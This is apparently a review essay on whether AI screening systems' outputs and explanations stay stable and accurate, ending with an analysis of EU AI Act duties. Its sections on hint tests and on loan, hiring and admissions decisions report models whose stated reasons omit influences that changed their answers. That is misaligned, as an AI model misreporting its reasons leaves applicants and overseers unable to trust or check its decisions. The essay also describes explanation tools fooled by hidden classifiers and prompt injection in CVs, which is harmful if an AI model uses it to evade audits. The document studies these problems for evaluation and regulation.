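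*RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Workday, tested both kinds of change. Four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, explained why an online shop had recommended a product to a user. The researchers then altered the user's shopping history in five ways, each at five levels of severity, and asked for a new explanation of the same recommendation. With 20 invented users, this gave 500 pairs of explanations per model.

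Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines overlap in words, overlap in key terms, similarity in phrasing and similarity in length.

| Change to the shopping history | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random extra items, as from accidental clicks | 0.509 |
| Items in a different order | 0.506 |
| Extra items from categories the user rarely visits | 0.509 |
| Some items replaced to imitate a change in taste | 0.512 |
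| Missing ratings, dates or categories | 0.511 |

In a post about the study, *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, Workday concludes that the models substantially rewrote their explanations even after trivial changes. The severity of a change hardly mattered, as the average score was 0.533 for the mildest changes and 0.524 for the most severe. Workday takes this to mean that the models react to the presence of a change rather than its size.

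Ordinary run-to-run variation could be a simpler cause of most of this result. The researchers report no comparison between two explanations of an unchanged history, which might also score about 0.5. If so, that would explain why one stray click seems to matter as much as a new set of interests. In at least some cases, however, the added noise did affect the explanations. After the researchers added sports items to the history of someone who mostly bought beauty products, the explanation for a skincare product also mentioned an active lifestyle.

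The score can't show whether the explanations kept their meaning, either. Workday reports that they mostly did, based on an average "semantic similarity" of 0.6, but the study computed this from the words the two texts shared. By that method, the two explanations in the loan example, one about debts and the other about savings, would look much alike. Workday also notes that the shopping data were synthetic and that nobody tested the workplace examples in its post.

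A test of whether explanations follow the evidence needs three comparisons. The invented scores below measure the overlap in cited reasons for three systems:

| Comparison with the original explanation | Follows the evidence | Varies at random | Never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, new run | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Irrelevant detail changed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Main reason no longer true | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

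Only the first system is satisfactory. The shopping study has no result for the first row of this table, and its results for the other two rows are similar to those in the middle column.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested a different kind of irrelevant change by giving models a tool named "reset_state" that had no effect on their task. Their self-reported aversiveness fell after they called it, from 4.66 to 3.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2.08 to 1.72 for GPT-5.1. These ratings describe the model's own state, not its reasons for a decision, but they suggest that a tool's name alone can change what a model reports about itself.

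### When the model changes

Most research on the consistency of written explanations doesn't examine change over time. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) defines "self-consistency" as agreement between a model's behaviour and its stated reasoning, which is closer to faithfulness, a subject of the next section. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) examines whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. Two studies from autumn 2026, however, compare the reasons successive versions of a model give for their judgments of the same texts.

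In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Of 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 62%, and Opus 5.5, released seven months later, recommended accepting 10%. Opus 5.5 did not recommend accepting any paper that Opus 4.6 had rejected.

The reasons changed too. In a smaller set of 22 to 24 reviews per model, lack of novelty was a criticism in 18% of reviews by Opus 4.6 and in 46% to 83% of those by later Claude models. Doubts about a paper's significance fell from 41% of reviews (nine) with Opus 4.6 to 21% (five) with Opus 5.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

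Guo also tested whether the new reasons contributed to the harsher verdicts:

1. Remove all scores and recommendations from the reviews that both versions wrote of 79 papers.
2. Ask each version to rate the remaining critiques, its own and the other version's, without seeing the papers.
3. Compare the ratings of the older and the newer critiques.

When the two versions rated the critiques, the newer critiques received an accepting rating 35 percentage points less often on average. GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from another company, produced the same gap. After Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language, the gap was still 24 points, so most of the difference came from the content rather than a harsher tone.

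The rewritten critiques by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. In a check on 30 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol found support in the text for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Both versions therefore gave mostly accurate reasons, and a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change in how many they listed.

Lists of such different lengths also distort the overlap in reasons. Even if all 12 of the older weaknesses appeared among the 27 newer ones, the Jaccard overlap would be only 12/27, or 0.44. It helps to also report the share of old reasons that recur, which here would be 100%.

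Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, asked whether a new model version that gives a different score does so for the same reasons or different ones. Old and new versions of three open models scored research proposals, and another language model compared their justifications. The table covers only proposals whose score changed by at least one point.

| Update | Same reasons, different score |
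|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 19% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 16% |

With Gemma and Mistral, most changes in score therefore came with changes in the defects the model cited. More defects didn't always mean a lower score. Qwen 3.6 cited 0.77 more defects per proposal than its predecessor but gave higher scores on average.

Some of these changes in reasons may be run-to-run variation. Zhang and Yang compared only one justification from each version, generated at a temperature of 0.6. They used a model to make the comparison and did not have people check its labels. Guo likewise counted weaknesses in only one review of each paper per model. Comparing two runs of the old version in the same way would show how often the reasons differ without an update.

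Evidence from repeated tests over weeks is even scarcer. The main example is the 30-day study of chatbots' ratings of presidential actions. The chatbots' comments stayed specific to each action, but the study's method could barely detect a gradual change in their reasons.

In such a test, unlike a test of live answers, the tester can store the explanations and extract the reasons from all of them at the end, using one judge and one list of categories. This avoids the judge drift described earlier. Switching to each new release of the judge might not make it more accurate anyway. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no significant gain in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between successive releases of the MiniMax model.

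## Does a stable system count as a robust or accurate one?

If a screening system gives the same scores and reasons month after month, its users may conclude that it is accurate and robust. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. The system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
2. Wrong answers vary from run to run, so an answer that never varies is probably right.
3. Answers that are right today and don't change will still be right next month.
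4. A system that is steady on identical inputs is also steady when the inputs or conditions change.

Repeated runs test only the first assumption. A system can pass every such test while the other three are false.

### The minimum error behind a disagreement

Instability does prove something about accuracy if each question has a single right answer. When two runs answer a question differently, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a tester runs N questions twice and the answers differ on a share d of them. The 2N answers then include at least dN errors, so

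average error ≥ dN / 2N = d/2

If 8% of applications get a different verdict in the second run, at least 4% of the verdicts across both runs are wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

More runs can raise this minimum. A model can't give the right verdict on a CV more often than it gives its most common verdict, so the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one is also a minimum error rate. In the screening test with seven runs per CV, that share was 5.6% for GPT-6 Luna, so at least 5.6% of its verdicts were wrong if each CV had one right verdict.

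The same reasoning applies to numbers. If an application scores 71 and then 58, and there is one right score, the two errors average at least half the gap, or 6.5 points. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, measured how much of the actual error this minimum captures. They described small invented populations for which they could calculate the exact probability of an event, then asked models for that probability in two equivalent formats. In one case, the model JEV gave 0.84 and 0.97 when the right answer was 0.694. Half the gap is 0.065, but the average error was 0.211. Across four systems, half the gap accounted for between 11% and 52% of the average error.

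### Perfect agreement at any error rate

For yes-or-no questions, the full formula is

average error = d/2 + s

Here s is the share of questions that both runs get wrong. A stability test measures d but not s. For a system that refuses every applicant, d is always zero, but the system wrongly refuses 10% of all applicants if 10% deserve an interview, and 90% if 90% do.

Real systems can also be stable and wrong. Kev, one of the models Chen and Li tested, repeated every answer exactly, yet its probabilities were off by 0.294 on average. JEV's answers differed by 0.019 between repeats, but its average error was smaller, at 0.186.

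A model can give the same answer on most runs and still be wrong, though many developers treat such agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question in a test. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers were the same in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but was right slightly more often.

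Agreement was still somewhat informative, as it correlated positively with correctness in every comparison (0.20 to 0.59). Part of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, which is stable but unrelated to the question. The data came from 53 participants in a university course who wrote their own prompts. The models are from 2025, so the 48% may not apply to newer ones.

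Constant errors may become a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but at least as many constant ones. A detector based on how much the answers varied worked well on varying errors, with an AUC of 0.88 for one model on science questions. On constant errors its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

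Step-by-step reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. Reasoning made wrong answers rarer, but in all ten comparisons it also made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model.

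### Errors that two models share

Testers often use a second model to check the first, in the hope that the two won't make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims independently, they both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, they both accept the same 5%.

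The researchers tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Models from different families made less similar errors (ρ = 0.26) than models from the same family (ρ = 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method of reading the verdicts, mixed-family pairs had a slightly higher share.

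Tan and colleagues are more optimistic about second models. Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one wrong answer on some questions, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of them. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because two models that are wrong about a true-or-false claim always agree, whereas an open question has many possible wrong answers.

Asking a model about opposite statements can expose some constant errors without labels. One number can't be both smaller and larger than another, so a model that accepts both statements has made a mistake. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of these both also accept the true one. The test then proves 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, because a model that accepts only the false statement doesn't contradict itself.

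### Identical inputs and edited ones

A model can be fairly steady on one wording of a question and give a different answer to another. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which the model Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". When called with 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which does not change what the program does, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 runs.

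By contrast, no edit to an application can change the decision of the system that refuses everyone. Its accuracy is the same on original and reworded applications, so it would get a perfect score on the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use to measure robustness. But it isn't robust under a definition that requires a system to keep performing acceptably, because its performance was never acceptable. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the system's accuracy on the original inputs.

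### Changes that should happen

Stability does allow a firm conclusion about accuracy over time if someone has measured the accuracy once. As long as the right answers stay the same, an unchanged answer is exactly as right or wrong as before. Only changed answers can affect the error rate, so

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ d

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in the two periods. Suppose a system got 90% of a set of cases right in March, and 3% of its answers to them have changed by April. Its accuracy on those cases is now between 87% and 93%, and the tester needs no new labels to know this.

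The same inequality means that a system can't become more accurate without changing some of its answers. Going from 90% to 98% accuracy changes at least 8% of them, so a rule that allowed no more than 5% to change would forbid the improvement. A stability test would have recorded Anthropic's fix for its compiler fault as drift.

New facts can also change the right answer. If an applicant pays off a debt between two runs, a refusal in March and an approval in April may both be correct, and the d/2 bound no longer applies. A frozen credit model, by contrast, keeps giving the same answers when they should change.

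### Stability without improvement

A provider can make outputs more stable without improving the system. A cache stores each answer and returns it when the identical input arrives again. A fixed seed repeats the same random draws. An applicant who has a 70% chance of "invite" on each run when the seed varies could get "reject" on every run once the seed is fixed. The result still depends on chance, through the choice of seed, and one extra space in the file might reverse it. Testers can detect this by varying the seed or making trivial edits to the file.

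Majority voting reduces the variation itself. If the system takes the majority verdict of 15 runs, two such votes on this applicant will differ 9.5% of the time, compared with 42% for single runs. But if the right verdict is "reject", voting raises the chance of a wrong verdict from 70% to 95%. Voting can often make accuracy worse on difficult questions. Althoubi cites a study in which it reduced accuracy on 57% of hard science questions for one model and 66% for another.

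Providers can also game a fixed test set. If a provider knows which 50 applications a tester resubmits each month, it can tune the system until those 50 always get the same result, while other applicants' results keep varying. Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that developers can similarly optimise explanations for a particular metric without making them reflect how the model produces its results.

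### Different reasons can both be true

The d/2 bound doesn't hold for most explanations. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with high debts or low savings, and an applicant has both. If one run cites the debts and the next cites the savings, both explanations are true even though they have no reason in common.

The bound applies again when an explanation has to give something with a single right value. If Kernel SHAP estimates the contribution of experience at 10 points in one run and 14 in the next, with the same model and background data, the two estimates are off by at least 2 points on average. But even an exact Shapley value is right only by SHAP's own definition, and it may not describe the decision well.

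A constant reason can also be false. A system could attach "insufficient experience" to every refusal, whatever the cause. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that hid the real basis for their decisions. LIME and SHAP rely on altered cases that often look unlike real ones, so the researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart. Their classifier rated real defendants' risk of reoffending by race alone but used a harmless invented feature for altered records, so the explanations pointed to that feature instead of race. Repeating the explanations wouldn't have exposed the trick, because it was built into the model.

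### Do reasoning models report what influenced them?

A language model's explanation can leave out an important influence even when nobody has built in such a trick. Researchers often test for this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

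In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, individual models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers influenced by hints. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning text before the answer, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint in either place. Someone who read only the final answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

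The exact rates depend on how researchers detect an acknowledgement. Three detection methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. In a separate paper on this comparison, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or visual marks, taking more samples barely raised that chance.

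Variation between runs was useful in the professor case because it revealed an influence that a single explanation usually left out. But an applicant normally receives only one explanation. If each run had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a set of 16 runs would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but 87% of applicants would receive an explanation that left it out.

Similar omissions occur outside artificial hint tests, in decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions by changing one attribute of an application at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion. When the decision changed with religion, the model cited religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time.

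In one pair of applications with identical finances, Claude cited the same debt-to-income ratio for both decisions. It treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal, but as outweighed by good credit in the approval. A test that compared only the cited factors would have rated these explanations as stable. The researchers ran each version once, so any single pair could differ by chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the average gap over 2,500 applications.

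Newer models have the same problem. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models' stated reasons left out factors that changed their decisions and stressed others that had little influence. In the first stage, 92% to 100% of the reasons fell into one category, expected value. The reasons were therefore highly consistent but gave little indication of what would change a decision.

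Larger models seem to be better at identifying what would change their answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed edits to an input that were meant to change their own answer. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that did so.

### The case for measuring stability

Stability tests are useful because they don't require knowing the correct answers. A lender waits a year to learn who defaults, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. A repeated run gives a lower bound on the error rate within minutes.

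Under some conditions, disagreement between two trained versions of a model can estimate their whole error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same data and compared the two versions on unlabelled cases. The share of cases on which they disagreed was close to their error rate.

This works if the networks are collectively well calibrated. Suppose 80% of the networks answer "invite" for each applicant in a group, and "invite" is right for 80% of the group. A randomly chosen network is then wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and two random networks disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. But Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, which is when the estimate matters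 most. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels. GPT-4.1's repeated runs in Ding's study were far from calibrated in this sense. On average, 89% of its answers to a science question agreed, but the most common answer was right only 48% of the time.

Instability is also unfair in itself, even when nobody can say which verdict is right. If two applicants with identical files each have a 70% chance of an invitation, they will get different results 42% of the time, and the employer can't give the rejected one a reason that doesn't apply equally to the other. Their equal chance doesn't justify this as it would in a lottery, which is an accepted way to share out scarce places, because people who enter a lottery know that it is one. The screening system presents its result as a judgment of merit and attaches a reason to it.

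A system that gives identical answers to identical files can still treat applicants unequally, because real applicants hardly ever submit identical files. In Chen and Xiao's résumé test, changes in presentation alone often reversed the verdict on which candidate was better. Caching those verdicts would make them perfectly repeatable but would not remove the unequal treatment. A stable system could also be unfair by consistently favouring one religion.

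Justified changes also lead to unequal treatment. If an employer corrects a fault in April, the system may invite someone it would have rejected in March. A March applicant with the same file then has a reasonable complaint, even though the new decision is correct. Leaving the fault in place would treat both applicants alike, but it would wrongly reject both. To treat both correctly, the employer would also have to review the March rejections.

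## What do the rules for high-risk AI require over time?

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to keep performing well, but not to keep giving the same answers. A provider may therefore change many outputs to correct a fault and still comply. Stable outputs do not make a system compliant if it wrongly refuses every applicant. The Act sets few numerical requirements, and the European standards that should supply the detail are mostly unfinished.

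The duties fall on the provider, which places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the recruitment example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* has five numbered paragraphs, and some papers cite the wrong ones. Tamponi and colleagues, for example, cite 15(3) for the duty of resilience and 15(4) for the rule on feedback loops. Both are in 15(4), and 15(3) is about declaring accuracy.

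Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those three respects throughout their lifecycle. A system that misjudges 40% of applicants every month is consistent but not appropriately accurate. A credit model that is accurate at launch but becomes less so over time fails the consistency requirement, even if nobody has changed it. Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

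Article 15(2) concerns the Commission, which has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It places no duty on providers.

Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics, which gives deployers a figure to compare with later results. But as Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the provider chooses the metric. A poor choice can hide a decline. The US veterans' risk score described earlier kept the same accuracy while a smaller share of its warnings proved correct, so a provider that declared only accuracy could have reported consistent performance.

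Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether in the system or its surroundings. The Act does not define "inconsistencies", and run-to-run variation might count as one within the system. If it does, a provider whose system sometimes invites and sometimes rejects the same applicant has to reduce that variation as far as possible, for instance with batch-invariant kernels or majority votes. The wording also fits a narrower reading, in which the system only has to cope with problems such as contradictory dates in an application.

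The same paragraph allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. A recruitment provider could keep a second model ready in case the first model's endpoint fails. This keeps the service running, but people who apply on the day of a failure get scores from a different distribution than everyone else. Holding their applications until the first model is back avoids mixing the two models' scores.

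The last part of Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after launch. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Feedback loops can also affect a model that no longer learns, as when its warning changes how a hospital treats a patient. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may have to address these loops under Article 15(1), because the loops can make the model less accurate.

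Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. According to Nolte and colleagues, cybersecurity concerns deliberate causes like these, while robustness concerns accidental ones. A hidden instruction to the model in a CV would therefore test cybersecurity, and garbled formatting would test robustness.

### The meaning of "consistently" and "appropriate"

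Nolte and colleagues note that the Act does not define "consistent" or "lifecycle". Article 15 refers to a system's lifecycle and Article 12 to its lifetime. The two words may be synonyms, or "lifetime" may cover only the period of use and "lifecycle" everything from design to retirement. The difference matters little for a system already in use, because both terms cover the period of use.

The meaning of "consistent" matters more. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a low variance in a metric such as accuracy could count as consistent performance. They add that some variation is unavoidable and that the acceptable amount depends on the context. Variance alone would be a poor test, however, as these invented monthly figures show:

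| Pattern | Accuracy in six months (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting fall | 90, 90, 90, 80, 80, 80 | 25 |
| Lasting improvement | 80, 80, 80, 90, 90, 90 | 25 |
| Fluctuation | 90, 80, 90, 80, 90, 80 | 25 |
| Always poor | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0 |

Under a rule based on variance, the first three systems would rank equally and the fourth would rank higher. The rule would also have to allow for sampling error. If a system's true accuracy stays at 90% and the provider checks 100 cases a month, chance alone gives the monthly figures a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 9. It would make more sense to read the two halves of 15(1) together as requiring a system to stay above an appropriate minimum for as long as it is in use. A provider could then test whether accuracy has fallen below that minimum by more than chance would explain.

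The required level of robustness is also unclear. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level, while "as resilient as possible" in Article 15(4) sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues treat 15(4) as the more specific rule, so they read "appropriate" robustness as "as resilient as possible". They attribute the strict wording to providers having more control over accidental faults than over attacks by outsiders.

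But they also note that Article 8 takes the system's purpose and the state of the art into account, and that Article 9 lets providers balance the requirements and accept some remaining risk. This weakens the strict reading considerably. A provider could make verdicts steadier by taking a majority vote of 100 runs instead of 15, but it would be odd to call a system unlawful because it used only 15. "As possible" probably means as far as current methods reasonably allow, which regulators and courts would have to decide case by case.

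Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds. They argue that "robust" has no usable meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. They compare two studies of neural networks that classify medical images, one for kidney cancer and one for signs of tuberculosis. Both studies measured the AUC before and after a disturbance. A single robustness threshold would not suit both, because the kidney study deliberately manipulated the images with six kinds of attack, while the tuberculosis study moved the model from Chinese to American X-rays.

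Checking consistency over time also requires choosing a period. A monthly accuracy check can work for the hospital systems described earlier, whose outcomes arrived within weeks, but not for consumer loans.

Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. Testing the model alone can miss problems in the rest of the system, as it would have with Claude Code in spring 2026.

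### Duties before and after launch

Several other articles determine when a provider has to test and what happens afterwards.

**Testing.** Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout the lifecycle and to test the system before it goes on the market. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and they must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring repeated runs. A probabilistic threshold could be "at most 2% of applications get a different verdict in a second run", which a provider can only check by running applications twice. But the provider chooses the threshold and could instead set a maximum error rate and run each case once. Because the threshold must be "prior defined", the provider may not choose it after seeing the results.

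Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy and robustness that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them, such as a recession for a credit model. The instructions must also describe any changes the provider has planned, the system's expected lifetime, and the maintenance it needs and how often, including software updates. Deployers therefore learn about planned changes, but the article doesn't require anyone to announce a change that the provider did not expect.

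**Logs.** Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial modifications and support monitoring after launch. The Act lists minimum contents, such as the input data that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't expressly require a recruitment system to store each application with the model version, settings and output, although a tester can't repeat an old run without them.

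Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for credit, because a lender would delete its logs before it knew who had repaid. However, data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data, which can conflict with keeping logs for longer.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions for use. If those instructions don't mention repeated runs, an employer using the system has no clear duty to do any. If the employer has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system.

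**Monitoring by the provider.** Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so they can evaluate whether it still complies. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Much of the data has to come from deployers, and some of it, such as the later performance of rejected applicants, will never exist. A recruitment provider can rerun old applications without such data, but the Act doesn't specifically require this, so the provider must decide whether to include reruns in its monitoring plan.

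### When a change requires a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

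| Event | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The provider updates a model within limits that it described in the first assessment | No new assessment |
| A supplier replaces the model behind a general name, and the system wrongly rejects more applicants | New assessment if this affects compliance and the provider had not planned for the replacement |
| A supplier moves to new chips, and a few near-ties come out differently | New assessment only if this unplanned change affects compliance |
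| The provider adapts a recruitment tool to help choose whom to dismiss | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |
| The labour market changes while the model stays frozen | No new assessment, but the provider must correct the system if it no longer complies |

The last row follows from the definition of a substantial modification, which covers only changes to the system itself. Data drift and concept drift don't count, however much accuracy a frozen model loses. If the system no longer complies, Article 20 still requires the provider to take corrective action. Retraining the model may itself be a substantial modification, so providers have good reason to describe regular retraining, and its limits, in the first assessment.

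Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes only for systems that continue to learn after launch. The definition in Article 3(23) is not limited to those systems, so planned changes to other systems should be exempt too.

For recruitment tools and most other systems listed in Annex III of the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it also makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial. The change detectors described earlier can alert the provider to an unannounced update, but they can't show whether the update affects compliance. To determine that, the provider has to compare the system's accuracy and robustness with the levels it declared.

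Many providers also depend on another company's model. As amended in July 2026, Article 25(4) requires the provider and the supplier of an AI model to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendment also allows fines for breaches of this duty. The article doesn't expressly require notice of updates, but a recruitment provider can hardly judge whether a change is substantial without knowing that the model has changed, so it has a strong argument for including such notice in the agreement.

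### Does the Act require stable explanations?

In the Workday study of word attributions, Zhang and colleagues say the Act requires high-risk systems to provide explanations that are "consistent and auditable". They cite the Act as a whole, not a particular article, and neither of the two articles that deal most directly with explanations contains this requirement.

Article 13 aims to enable deployers to understand a system's outputs and use them appropriately, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*. Where applicable, the instructions for use must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and must help deployers interpret that output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to engineering practices, links explainability techniques to both requirements. But the words "where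 applicable" suggest that a system can comply without explaining each decision. Article 13 also doesn't mention consistency between explanations.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of almost any system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant, for example, can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which the employer, not the software, must provide. The explanation covers a single past decision, so it does not have to be consistent with any other explanation.

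Each half of the claim has some basis elsewhere in the Act. Article 12 requires logs that make a system's operation traceable, which helps auditors, but it doesn't require auditable explanations. Article 15(1) requires consistency, but only in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that encoder models may not meet this requirement because of their high flip rates, but those rates don't measure stability over time.

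Unstable explanations can still be evidence of a breach of existing duties. Suppose the recruitment system gives an applicant 66 points in every run, but its explanation cites a missing certificate in one run and a gap in employment in the next. A recruiter can't tell which reason to rely on, so the system may not be transparent enough to make its output interpretable, as Article 13 requires. If the applicant asks for an explanation and the employer passes on whichever reason the system generates, the employer may also fail to give the main elements of the decision, which Article 86 requires. If both reasons are true, a meaningful explanation should arguably mention both.

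The provider's advertising could create a stronger duty. Article 9 requires testing to ensure consistent performance for the intended purpose, and Article 3(12) defines that purpose partly by the provider's sales materials. If a provider advertises that its tool gives reliable reasons for every rejection, giving those reasons is arguably part of the intended purpose, so the reasons would have to be consistent. This reading is plausible but goes further than the Act's wording on explanations.

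Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, and a false one would not comply even if the company gave the same one every time.

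Zhang and colleagues also warn that stable explanations can be misleading. Yet they treat stability as a regulatory matter when they advise companies to use a model with 70 billion parameters for audits and compliance. That model costs 636 times as much as BERT, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters cost 64 times as much as BERT. A company may have good reasons to pay for steadier explanations, but it should not assume that the Act requires them or that steadiness alone is enough to comply. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches by operators, which include providers and deployers.

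### Dates and standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| What happens | Date |
|---|---|
| The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due | 2 September 2027 |
| Duties start for systems on the Annex III list, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
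| Duties start for AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities must comply | 2 August 2030 |

The regulation also changed Article 72, but only its third paragraph. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* shows the earlier wording, which required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template. Providers still have to monitor their systems and write a plan, but have more freedom in how they do it.

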